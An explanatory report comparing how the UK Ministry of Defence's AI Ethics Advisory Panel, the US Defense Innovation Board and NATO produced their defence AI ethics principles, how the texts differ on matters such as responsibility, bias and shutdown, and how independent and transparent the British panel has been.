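# The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel compared with the US and NATO defence AI principles

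## How the three sets of principles were written

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI) in February 2020. NATO adopted six, which it calls the Principles of Responsible Use, in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published five in June 2022. The Defense Innovation Board, a federal advisory committee of people from industry, universities and think tanks, wrote the US principles, which the DoD revised before adopting them. The AI Ethics Advisory Panel (the Panel), a group of officials and outside experts invited by the MOD, commented on drafts of the British principles.

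Each ethical principle is a sentence or two about a quality that an AI system should have, such as reliability, or a duty of the people who build and use it, such as remaining responsible for what it does. The principles add to the law rather than replace it. Armed forces must obey the laws of war with or without AI, and both NATO and the MOD wrote that their principles do not "affect or supersede" existing obligations. According to the US Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), the Board meant its principles to deal only with new questions that the department's older rules might not cover.

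The British principles are an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). In it, officials said the principles should guide how the MOD handled problems such as biased data and unpredictable behaviour, form the core of the UK's position in talks on international norms, and give project teams a set of characteristics to build towards. NATO also wanted a common baseline to help its members' AI systems work together, since their forces fight together.

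All three sets of principles cover far more than weapons. The MOD's apply "from battlespace to back office", the Defense Innovation Board's to combat and non-combat systems, and NATO's to every type of AI application. A separate DoD directive already covered autonomy in weapon systems, but not AI as such or AI outside weapons. The principles' breadth needed some justification in Britain, because public debate centred on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision and have been the subject of UN talks in Geneva. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), the minutes of the Panel's first meeting, records that Merel Ekelhof, a member on exchange at the DoD's Joint AI Center, asked the MOD to state explicitly that the principles covered fields such as healthcare and logistics, so that the debate would not narrow to autonomous weapons.

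### The United States: an outside board and a public vote

The US principles go back to a protest at Google over its work for the DoD on Project Maven, an early attempt to use AI to identify suspected militants, possibly for drone strikes. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. After the protest, Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) attributed the request mainly to the DoD's dependence on Silicon Valley, because it needed the engineers and feared more refusals. He also saw the request as a response of sorts to campaigners for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

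The order of events fits Klare's explanation, though the Defense Innovation Board gave other reasons. Its *AI Principles* cites heavy Chinese and Russian investment in AI and argues that norms should be discussed long before any incident. The DoD's own AI strategy had also promised guiding principles. None of this rules out a wish to win back engineers. The Board was well placed to reassure them because its chair, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

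The Board received the task in July 2018 and spent 15 months on it. It invited comments online and in person and received almost 200 pages. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose guests included winners of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science), retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. In all, it consulted more than 100 experts from inside and outside the DoD. An informal DoD working group, which included officials from partner nations, met monthly to help. The Board also tested the draft in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses, and in a table-top exercise. Both were meant to check the principles against realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence about how AI might be used in war.

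The red-team session was secret, and Klare described the roundtables as closed-door meetings. Outsiders could still submit their views in writing. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, submitted a formal statement calling for human control over all weapons and the automatic deactivation of autonomous systems that lose contact with their operators. Some Board members thought the draft did not adequately ensure that a system behaving in unintended ways could be shut down, and the Board amended it.

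On 31 October 2019 the Board met in public at Georgetown University in Washington and unanimously approved the five principles. The vote was not binding. The Board does not speak for the DoD, and its members wrote that the DoD had "the sole responsibility" for deciding what to do with their recommendations. They also made twelve proposals for putting the principles into effect, starting with a proposal that the DoD formalise the principles through official channels. Klare wrote that December that the fate of the recommendations was unknown.

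The decision lay with the Secretary of Defense, by then Mark Esper. On 24 February 2020 the DoD announced that it had formally adopted five principles based on the Board's (Lopez, 2020, *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*). It kept the Board's five headings but rewrote the sentences under them.

### NATO: a text among governments

NATO wrote its principles without putting an outside board in charge. In the public summary of its 2021 AI strategy, which contains the principles, NATO traced them to the approaches of its member states and to "relevant work in applicable international fora". It added that some members already had national principles. The United States was one of these members, and each of the five American headings closely resembles one of NATO's six. Some allied officials may have had inside knowledge of the American text, since partner nations had taken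 part in the DoD's monthly working group, but neither institution's account documents whether or how the American list shaped NATO's.

NATO's defence ministers met on 21 October 2021, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The day before, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg had told reporters in Brussels that authoritarian regimes were racing to develop AI and autonomous systems. The ministers then released the strategy, as Security Affairs reported in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. In a later version of the strategy, NATO wrote that the Allies had endorsed the principles.

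NATO works by consensus, so its AI principles had to be acceptable to every member government. This gives them wide political backing and makes their authorship hard to trace. The public summary does not name the drafters, give the number of experts or mention public comments. It describes companies and universities as partners in developing and adopting AI, not as contributors to the principles.

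### The United Kingdom: officials first, advisers second

The UK published its principles last, but officials had started work on them well before NATO's ministers met. In 2018, a government security review identified AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue for defence. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team inside the MOD, took responsibility for the ethics and partnered with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on trustworthy uses of data and AI.

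CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) gives the centre's account of the partnership. Its staff helped to consult experts in AI, defence and military ethics, and deliberately included critics of defence. They also ran workshops in which people from universities, industry and the armed forces invented future scenarios for military AI and worked out how a government might best respond. The CDEI concluded that an ethical framework had to build on existing military doctrine, law and lines of accountability, and had to cover an AI system's whole life, from procurement to use. The work was then divided into writing the principles, creating an ethics panel and putting the principles into practice across the MOD. The CDEI therefore contributed to both the British principles and the Panel that reviewed them.

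At the Panel's first meeting, on 1 March 2021, the MOD official Chris Moore-Bick reported over a year of consultation with more than 120 people from more than 80 organisations. In June 2022 both the MOD and the CDEI said that the work had taken about 18 months and involved more than 100 stakeholders. The numbers of people are compatible, but the dates are harder to reconcile, because the consultation Moore-Bick described was already well under way by December 2020, 18 months before June 2022. The CDEI may have counted only its formal partnership with the MOD. On any of these figures, the British consultation involved about as many experts as the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* mentions no equivalent of the American public comments. It lists the MOD's methods as interviews, roundtables, workshops and tests of the principles against hypothetical uses of AI.

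The MOD had a complete draft of its principles by the time the Panel met. Moore-Bick told the members that the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit had created them, and one of his colleagues presented them with a prepared question about each. Several members found the first principle, then called Humanity, unclear or too close to the law of war. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an ethicist at Oxford, objected that the second conflated responsibility and accountability. The MOD promised to collate the comments and show the Panel a new version. Officials later renamed both principles, so the criticism probably had some effect, but the MOD kept control of the drafting.

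The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) writes on its web page *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel* that the members' expertise "underpinned" the development of the principles, but one member told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that "so far, all we have done is to be provided with a draft" and to give feedback. Her evidence appears in *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones and military AI. The minutes of the Panel's first meeting support her account of the procedure. "Underpinned" is too strong because the Panel first met after a year of consultation, when there was already a full draft, although the CDEI's consultation may have reached some of the same people earlier.

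Publication took much longer than the MOD had expected. In March 2021 Moore-Bick spoke of "the coming months". On 7 October 2021, two weeks before NATO's ministers met, the Panel's new chair was still telling members that the MOD would publish soon, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). The principles came out on 15 June 2022 alongside the Defence AI Strategy, nearly eight months after NATO's. Because the UK is a member of NATO, its officials had a national draft while the alliance was settling a common text, and they could read the finished NATO list before publishing their own. The CDEI wrote that the British framework was meant to harmonise with the approaches of allies. The Panel had little to do with the last stage, at least in formal session. It met three times before publication, and if the session planned for 26 March 2021 went ahead,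 the October meeting was the last of the three.

### What outsiders could see, and who decided

| | DoD | NATO | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the draft | Defense Innovation Board | Member states | Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, with the CDEI |
| Outside consultation | More than 100 experts inside and outside the DoD; almost 200 pages of public comments | None mentioned in the public summary | More than 120 people from over 80 organisations, some of them within defence |
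| Who had the final say | Secretary of Defense | Defence ministers of the member states | The MOD and its ministers |
| Date | Recommended 31 October 2019, adopted 24 February 2020 | October 2021 | 15 June 2022 |

The largest difference was in how much the public could see while the principles were being written. Anyone could read the Defense Innovation Board's text for almost four months before the DoD adopted its own version, and anyone can still compare the two. In the UK, under the *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2020), officials kept minutes but did not publish them, and outside members could not disclose the details of discussions or share the papers. Under the terms, the public could seek this information only through a freedom of information request. When the MOD published its policy in 2022, it named the Panel's members but left out the terms of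 reference, as Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) pointed out.

In September 2023 the chair told the Panel's sixth meeting that the MOD now wanted to publish minutes proactively, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The minutes of March 2021 are now public, with some remarks removed. Readers can use them to reconstruct part of the early draft, but they came out too late to be much help to anyone who wanted to influence the policy.

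In each case, the institution that would use the AI, or its member governments, made the decision. The Board could only recommend, and the Panel had no decision-making powers; its chair, a senior MOD official, was responsible for advising ministers. But the Board's recommendations were published, so the people who had commented on them could see if the DoD departed from them. The MOD could set aside a Panel member's objection without anyone outside the room knowing about it.

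The Panel is a group of advisers, while the American and NATO principles are texts, so the MOD's five principles should be compared with the DoD's five and NATO's six. The Panel's closest counterpart is the Defense Innovation Board, which also advises a defence ministry and has no power to make decisions. The match is loose, because the Board advises the DoD on technology in general and wrote the AI principles as a single project, whereas Stephen Lovegrove, the Panel's first chair, told its members that the MOD intended them to be a permanent source of scrutiny on AI ethics. NATO had no standing body until October 2022, a year after its ministers endorsed its principles, when it created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO describes this board as a forum for Allies and the focal point of its work on responsible AI.

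The Panel kept meeting after the principles came out. At its eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, members discussed how to update the 2022 policy, and the MOD had not yet confirmed the Panel's future chair, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). By autumn 2026 the MOD had replaced the Panel with a new AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026).

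## What the principles say and where they differ

The three lists overlap heavily. The US Department of Defense (DoD), NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) all want reliable AI systems that their staff understand, with little unintended bias and with people answering for what the systems do. But they chose different things to make into principles and explained them at different lengths. The DoD's 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, has one sentence for each principle, and NATO used one or two. The MOD's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* has a headline sentence for each principle, followed by two to four paragraphs of explanation that contain most of the specific duties.

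| Subject | DoD (2020) | NATO (2021) | MOD (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No principle; the law is in the introduction | **Lawfulness:** Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" | No principle; the law is in the preamble and a separate chapter |
| People affected | No principle | No principle | **Human-Centricity:** staff assess and consider a system's good and bad effects on humans throughout its life |
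| Responsibility | **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | **Responsibility and Accountability:** people apply appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility to ensure accountability | **Responsibility:** the MOD clearly establishes human responsibility, accountability for outcomes and the means of human control |
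| Understanding | **Traceable:** relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | **Explainability and Traceability:** AI is appropriately understandable and transparent, with reviewable methods and sources, and NATO or its members verify it | **Understanding:** relevant individuals appropriately understand systems and their outputs, and designers build in the means to do so |
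| Bias | **Equitable:** the DoD takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | **Bias Mitigation:** Allies take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets | **Bias and Harm Mitigation:** those responsible proactively reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms, including when systems learn, change or move to new uses |
| Reliability | **Reliable:** AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life | **Reliability:** much the same, with "robustness" in place of "effectiveness", and with NATO or national certification | **Reliability:** systems are "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" |
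| Systems that misbehave | **Governable:** engineers design AI to fulfil its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | **Governability:** much the same, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction" | No principle; parts of the other principles apply |

### Law and the people affected

Only NATO made lawfulness a principle. The principle covers human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law of war), but only "as applicable", and what applies varies because the Allies have not all accepted the same treaties. The United States, for instance, has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the MOD cites as the basis for its legal reviews of new weapons.

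The DoD and the MOD both refer to the law before listing their principles. The DoD's announcement describes an existing framework of the Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the statute on the armed forces), the law of war, treaties and long-standing norms. The MOD's preamble calls domestic and international law the foundation for its use of AI. In a separate chapter, the MOD commits itself to the four core principles of humanitarian law (distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality) and accepts that using any weapon that fails to meet them would be illegal.

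An unlawful system is therefore as unacceptable to the DoD and the MOD as it is to NATO. However, an official who used only the five American or British principles as a checklist could overlook lawfulness, which is one of NATO's six. The MOD's 2024 directive on AI, JSP 936, reduces that risk by requiring compliance with the law as well as the five principles, according to the summary in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, 2024).

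Human-Centricity is the one British principle without a US or NATO counterpart. Under it, the MOD undertakes to treat civilians, its own personnel and even "targets of military action" with respect. Staff should give priority to human life and wellbeing and consider wider concerns such as the environment, "while taking account of military necessity". The principle also applies to the decision whether to use AI at all. Using a system may be unethical if the harm to people outweighs the benefits, and there may be a strong ethical case for using one that would lead to better outcomes.

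NATO comes closest in a passage outside its six principles, where it promises risk or impact assessments before deployment. The British duty is broader, but it is still a duty to assess and consider, so officials who weighed a serious harm and decided the benefits were greater would have complied with it.

### Judgment, control and the off switch

The American phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" comes from the DoD's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force. The Defense Innovation Board extended the phrase to every use of AI, including healthcare and logistics. To explain it, the Board's supporting document quotes a 2016 statement to UN weapons talks, in which the US delegation argued that no single standard could fit all weapons. The right level depends, in the delegation's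 view, on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are, how quickly conditions change and what the mission is.

The DoD's adopted sentence includes none of these factors. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and objected that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. Her objection applies at least as well to NATO's six short principles, which use "appropriate" or "appropriately" three times.

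The MOD also lets the level of human control vary with the context, so its standard is just as flexible about how much control is enough. It is stricter about documenting that control and naming who is responsible. Under the Responsibility principle, officials must describe how people control a system and the limits of that control. A designated duty holder, who manages the risks to life, should not accept responsibility for the system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to those risks. Neither the DoD nor NATO included such a step in its principles.

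For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the MOD requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean real-time supervision or limits that a person sets in advance. The MOD gives the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic weapons may have to fire faster than a human could react. The wording in the MOD's annex on autonomous weapons is "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the British position as "meaningful human control", which is stricter, since a person can be involved in using a weapon without controlling each attack.

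None of the five British principles mentions switching a system off. They address it only indirectly, through the duty to define human control, the suggestion that staff may need to know how a system can fail, and a reference to "safeguards and performance thresholds" under Bias and Harm Mitigation. A duty holder could reject a system without an off switch as too hard to control, or accept it if satisfied with its other controls.

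NATO's wording does not strictly require disengagement or deactivation, because it gives them only as examples of the "steps" that people must be able to take. The Defense Innovation Board also avoided an absolute rule, noting that the DoD already had non-AI systems that it could not turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. Even so, British engineers have to infer a shutdown requirement that the US principles state explicitly.

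### Understanding, bias and reliability

The DoD's Traceable principle is mainly about records. The Board suggested "datasheets" that would show who or what a data set covers, when its creators collected it and when users should stop relying on it. It also suggested logs of who used a system and for what purpose. The MOD's Understanding principle focuses on what people need to know to act ethically in their jobs, such as where a system should not be used and how well it performs. Where nobody can fully explain a machine learning model, the MOD must be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs". This wording is weaker than the American one on one point, because the DoD explicitly includes data sources in its auditable material. But the British principle also covers what suppliers, allies and civilians should understand, and the MOD promises as much openness as national security allows.

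The principles on bias address unintended bias. The Board wanted some bias in targeting systems, towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. It chose "equitable" over "fair" because of a DoD mantra that fights should not be fair. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat, where a program that selected people for promotion, for example, could repeat the prejudices in old personnel data. The MOD's principle also covers harms, including those from poor protection of personal data and "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability". It excludes harms that existing legal and ethical frameworks accept, which presumably include the deaths of lawful targets.

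On reliability, the DoD and NATO want developers to define a system's use and test it within that use. The MOD wants systems to perform within acceptable limits that staff review regularly, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting. None of the three sets a numerical limit. The Board admitted that traditional tests were insufficient for some machine learning systems, including those that keep learning, partly because it can be very hard to define where such a system is meant to work.

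### How the DoD changed the Board's wording

The DoD replaced the Board's "should" with "will" throughout, which turned recommendations into commitments. Its other changes went in both directions.

In its Responsible principle, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that "human beings" should exercise judgment and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems. The DoD changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel", added "and care" after "judgment", and removed "and outcomes". A commander who uses a system badly is still responsible for using it, but the principle no longer mentions responsibility for the results. The MOD included accountability for outcomes in its own principle and recognised that some responsibility may lie with outside suppliers.

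In the Equitable principle, the Board wanted the DoD to "avoid" unintended bias, but the DoD promised to "minimize" it. This is a lower standard, though a more realistic one, since the Board thought that every system has some bias. The DoD also dropped the Board's condition that the bias "would inadvertently cause harm to persons", so the adopted principle covers more kinds of bias. It removed the Board's reference to combat and non-combat systems from this principle too, but applied the whole list to both in its introduction.

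Under Traceable, the Board had written that "technical experts" should understand AI systems. The DoD improved this for people outside the laboratory by widening it to "relevant personnel", which can include operators and commanders. Under Reliable, the DoD replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". A robust system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, while an effective one may work only in the conditions its designers expected.

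The Board amended the Governable principle to address how systems would be shut down. According to Klare, the original text required the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behaviour, but did not specify whether a person or a machine would do it. Defense Daily (2019) reported that Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the Board, wanted an explicit principle that a human could reliably deactivate every DoD AI system. Schmidt proposed allowing either a human or an automatic system to do it. The discussion centred on the "off switch question", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Members settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

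The DoD then removed "human or automated", leaving a clause almost the same as the draft the Board had amended. It also removed the word "escalatory". The Board had feared that AI systems might react to an enemy's systems too fast for leaders to calm a crisis, and had suggested safeguards like the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. "Unintended behavior" still covers escalation but no longer names it. The DoD gave no reason for either cut in its announcement. Michael McQuade, who presented the principles to the Board, had told reporters that whether people or machines did the deactivating was "probably not as relevant" as being able to do it. Neither version includes Hillis's guarantee of a human switch.

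NATO's principles share wording with both American texts. "Judgment and care", "minimise" and "unintended consequences" match the DoD's version, and "robustness" matches the Board's. This supports the DoD official Michael Horowitz, who called the two sets of principles "very similar" and said this was no accident, according to Up & Coming Weekly's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*.

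### How the British draft changed

The Panel's minutes of 1 March 2021 include the headings of the MOD's draft principles and the members' comments on them, but not the full text of the draft. The headings were Humanity, Accountability, Explainability and Understanding, Bias and Harm Mitigation, and Reliability. By June 2022 the MOD had renamed Humanity as Human-Centricity and Accountability as Responsibility, and had shortened Explainability and Understanding to Understanding.

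Officials credited the Panel with some changes. According to the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) minutes, they presented a new version on 26 March 2021 based on the Panel's earlier feedback, and in October they reported "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments. The minutes do not list those changes. The MOD was also consulting other people, so a match between a comment and the final text does not prove that the comment led to the wording.

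Human-Centricity has the most matches with the panel's minutes. Besides the complaints about Humanity, the minutes record a suggestion to focus on whether using AI, or not using it, is justified in the light of military necessity. The final principle includes both ideas. It omits the phrase "where reasonably possible", which Angela McLean, the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, had wanted officials to clarify. At the second meeting, members discussed environmental damage, the place of national law and a possible ethical duty to develop some kinds of AI. The final text covers the environment and, in the preamble, UK law. It refers to a "strong ethical case" rather than a duty. Members also discussed whether "military necessity" would cause confusion with the law of war, but the MOD kept the term.

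The new Responsibility principle is consistent with Taddeo's view that moral responsibility should underpin accountability, since its headline sentence puts clear human responsibility first, as the means of ensuring accountability. But according to the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) minutes of the first meeting, Ekelhof favoured separate principles for accountability and control, and Richard Moyes, co-founder of the campaign group Article 36, also wanted to separate the two. The MOD left them together. A shutdown requirement would have fitted naturally in a separate principle on control, although Ekelhof doubted that control was a relevant concept for AI outside weapons.

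The results were mixed elsewhere:

- Moyes thought the draft's idea of harm too narrow, and Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought it put too much emphasis on bias when bad data management was often to blame. The final principle covers a wide range of harms and the careful management of data sets.
- Ekelhof found the draft's wording too restrictive and suggested "equitable and safe" as a replacement for Bias and Harm Mitigation. The MOD kept its heading and wrote the principles as things that staff "must" do.
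- Nick Colosimo of the arms company BAE Systems wanted acceptable thresholds for how often something could go wrong and how serious it could be. The MOD included "acceptable performance parameters" but no values.
- Moyes and Lovegrove wanted a clear distinction between weapons and other systems. The MOD dealt with autonomous weapons in a separate annex but did not sort the principles by type of system.

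### A target list with an out-of-date record

Suppose an AI tool ranks buildings as targets. Its database still lists one building as a militia headquarters, but the militia left two years ago and a clinic moved in. The tool ranks the building third, and an officer has to decide whether to approve a strike.

The law of war applies whichever list of principles the officer's superiors have adopted. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and NATO's Lawfulness principle restates the duty to obey it. But as the Defense Innovation Board pointed out, commanders are judged under that law by the information available to them at the time. An officer who relied on the old record in good faith might not have broken it, so the other principles still matter in this case.

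Traceable is the most useful principle on the DoD's list because it requires data sources to be auditable, so someone should be able to find out how old the record is. The Board's datasheets, which include dates for retiring data, would have made this easier, but the DoD did not write them into the principle. Testing under Reliable could miss the problem if the testers used accurate records. Equitable hardly applies because one stale entry is not a systematic bias, though old records for a whole district might be. The off switch in Governable is little help because the tool is ranking buildings as its designers intended, and the fault is in the data. Engineers could interpret the duty to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" as a reason to flag old records, but they could also decide that it did not go that far.

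NATO's list leads to similar results, with a few additions. Allies must be able to verify and validate the tool, and "appropriate human-machine interaction" could mean showing the officer the date of each record. NATO also promises a risk assessment before deployment, which would give staff a chance to notice that the database was going out of date.

The MOD's list comes closest to addressing the fault, because Bias and Harm Mitigation includes "carefully curating and managing datasets". Human-Centricity requires staff to consider the effects on civilians before anyone uses the tool. Under Responsibility, the MOD recognises that AI can blur accountability by sorting and filtering the information that decision-makers see. It requires a clear allocation of responsibility for each element of a system, so somebody should be accountable for the database as well as for the strike.

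Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke to the Panel about this kind of tool in December 2025. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's minutes, he argued that false information does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the tool's output. Panel members also wanted the MOD to establish ways for people to disagree with the machine. All three lists leave the details of such a safeguard to judgment. They set no maximum age for a record, require no second source, and give the officer no minimum time to check whether the building is still a headquarters.

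## How independent the advisers are

Advisers can be independent of a ministry in some respects but not others. Their independence depends on who appoints them and chairs their meetings, who decides what they discuss, how much the public can see, and whether the ministry can ignore them or close the body down. The MOD's Panel and the DoD's Defense Innovation Board differ considerably on these points. NATO had no standing panel of outside ethicists.

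### Who appoints and chairs

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's terms of reference, the Permanent Secretary, the department's top civil servant, convenes and chairs the Panel. Four other officials are members: the Chief Scientific Adviser, the Director General for Security Policy, the Director for Strategy, and the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military strategy and operations. Outsiders can join only by invitation. The Permanent Secretary also decides whether a conflict of interest should keep someone off the Panel.

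Less senior officials soon took over chairing the panel. Stephen Lovegrove, then Permanent Secretary, chaired the first meeting in March 2021. The Second Permanent Secretary, Laurence Lee, chaired in October, and a director general, Damian Parminter, in April 2023. Drone Wars UK, which obtained papers from the first five meetings under freedom of information law, concluded that top officials were losing interest. That conclusion looked premature for a while, because the Second Permanent Secretary chaired all of the next five meetings.

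By then the chair was Paul Lincoln, who also ran the programme the Panel advised on. He told a House of Lords committee that he had "overall responsibility to Ministers" for implementing the defence AI strategy, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Members' criticism therefore reached someone who could act on it, but any serious complaint about how the MOD was adopting AI was also a complaint about his own work.

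The Government Digital Service (GDS), another part of the British government, has since structured its own panel differently. Its Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026, has an independent chair and 14 external members, according to GDS. Ministers and senior officials attend to hear the advice first-hand, but they do not run the meeting.

Outsiders outnumbered officials on the MOD's Panel by nine to six, though the chair was an official, according to a membership list from the Ministry of Defence (2024). Mariarosaria Taddeo, Peter Lee, Gopal Ramchurn and David Whetham were academics. Nick Colosimo was an engineer at BAE Systems, Richard Moyes was a disarmament campaigner, and Merel Ekelhof, on exchange at the Pentagon's AI centre, attended in a personal capacity. Tabitha Goldstaub and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam came from technology and analytics businesses. Moyes's inclusion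 suggests that the MOD was not looking only for agreement.

Some of the academics also had financial links to the MOD. Drone Wars UK pointed out that Taddeo received research funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm. In 2024 a King's College London team led by Whetham won a competitive Dstl contract to build a training tool on AI ethics, and Whetham presented it to the Panel that September, according to MOD minutes. These links give the public a reason to want a list of members' interests, but they do not show that anyone withheld criticism, and Taddeo became the Panel's best-known internal critic.

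When Taddeo gave evidence to the Lords committee in 2023, Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, called the Panel "hybrid" and asked how members qualified, whether anyone had asked about their interests, and whether the government funded any of the academics' research. Taddeo replied that these were "very good questions, which the MOD should address". The terms of reference already committed the MOD to publishing members' conflicts of interest. But in May 2024, more than three years after the Panel first met, officials were still promising to contact members and compile a list of their conflicts, according to MOD minutes.

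The Defense Innovation Board worked under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most outside groups that advise US federal agencies. The Act requires each group to have a written charter, members with a balance of views, and safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. The DoD still chose the Board's members, but the chair came from outside the department.

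The Board's chair was Eric Schmidt, whose past at Google's parent company raised a different concern. Technology companies stand to gain if the Pentagon buys more AI, so people with ties to them may be reluctant to recommend that it buy less or rule out some uses altogether. Conflict-of-interest rules work best when a named company is bidding for a contract. They help less with general principles, which favour no single company but can make a whole market more respectable. Klare thought the Board had sought a compromise, enabling wider military use of AI while trying to reassure sceptics. Its members took wider use for granted, writing that AI "is and will be an essential capability".

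Schmidt's ties to industry may have kept the Board from making bolder proposals, but they did not make it more permissive than the DoD. The Board's text was stricter in places than the DoD's, which dropped responsibility for "outcomes".

### Who sets the agenda

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which drafted the British principles, was also the Panel's secretariat. Its staff briefed the members, supplied the evidence and kept the minutes, and they only had to circulate papers 48 hours before a meeting. The members therefore got most of what they knew about the principles from the unit that had drafted them.

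Officials had already published JSP 936, the MOD's directive on dependable AI, inside the department when the Panel met in May 2024. According to the MOD's minutes, they told members that they wanted advice on putting it into practice "rather than taking feedback on the text". Under the terms of reference, members should see relevant documents before publication. The MOD may have met that commitment with earlier drafts, since officials had shown the Panel a paper on implementation in April 2023, and the directive was not made public until November 2024. But staff across the department were already working to the text when the Panel discussed it in May 2024.

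At the same meeting, officials asked a much more open question about how the MOD should adapt its process for urgent wartime purchases if the equipment included AI. No such case had arisen yet, and the members had a chance to influence the policy while it was still being developed. One reply was that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed.

Members could also propose topics, with mixed results. In January 2024 Lincoln credited the Panel with recommending that officials study how real AI projects were applying the principles, according to the UK Ministry of Defence minutes. After Lee mentioned his research on drones that help medics find and assess casualties, he was invited to present it. That September he suggested a session on human dignity and public perceptions of autonomous weapons, but the suggestion does not appear in the minutes of the next two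 meetings. In February 2025 the Panel discussed agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with some independence, and Lincoln set the questions, according to the minutes. A policy adviser also said that officials planned to bring an analysis of the department's Responsible AI assurance statements to the following meeting, but the minutes of that meeting include no such item.

The Panel's main constraint was time. Its terms said it would normally meet no more than once a quarter and that members would give it about two hours each quarter. It met eleven times between 1 March 2021 and 3 December 2025, although a quarterly schedule would have allowed about twenty meetings. Three of the gaps between meetings lasted roughly nine months. The meetings with times in the minutes lasted between an hour and a half and two hours. If the others did too, the Panel sat for no more than 22 hours in almost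 five years. Taddeo told the Lords committee that in one discussion of an hour and a half, "we did not even scratch the surface of many issues".

In December 2025 the members asked to meet more often. According to the Ministry of Defence (MOD) minutes, they said the MOD "could do more to facilitate time" for the Panel to inform policy if it wanted to engage credibly with the issues. The chair said the secretariat would draw up a plan for regular meetings.

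American officials also influenced the Defense Innovation Board's work. The Secretary of Defense gave it the task of writing AI principles, and under the Federal Advisory Committee Act a federal officer must approve each committee's agenda and may adjourn its meetings. But the Board's members chose whom to consult and wrote the principles themselves, whereas the Panel could only comment on what officials brought it.

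### What the public can see

The Act also requires agencies to announce advisory committees' meetings in advance and, with limited exceptions, to open them to the public. Committees must keep detailed minutes and let people inspect their papers, and anyone can submit a written statement. The rules allow private fact-finding before a committee deliberates, so the Board could hold closed roundtables, but it had to debate and vote on its recommendations in public.

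No comparable statute applied to the Panel in Britain, so the MOD could decide what to publish, and at first it kept the minutes private. Members had been asking for more transparency since at least October 2021, and Taddeo told the Lords that the subject came up "whenever we meet". The MOD changed its position only in September 2023, after peers had questioned Taddeo in public and Drone Wars UK had published the papers it obtained. Lincoln opened that month's meeting by saying that interest in the Panel's work was increasing, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023). The timing suggests that outside pressure prompted the change, since the members' own requests had gone unmet for about two years.

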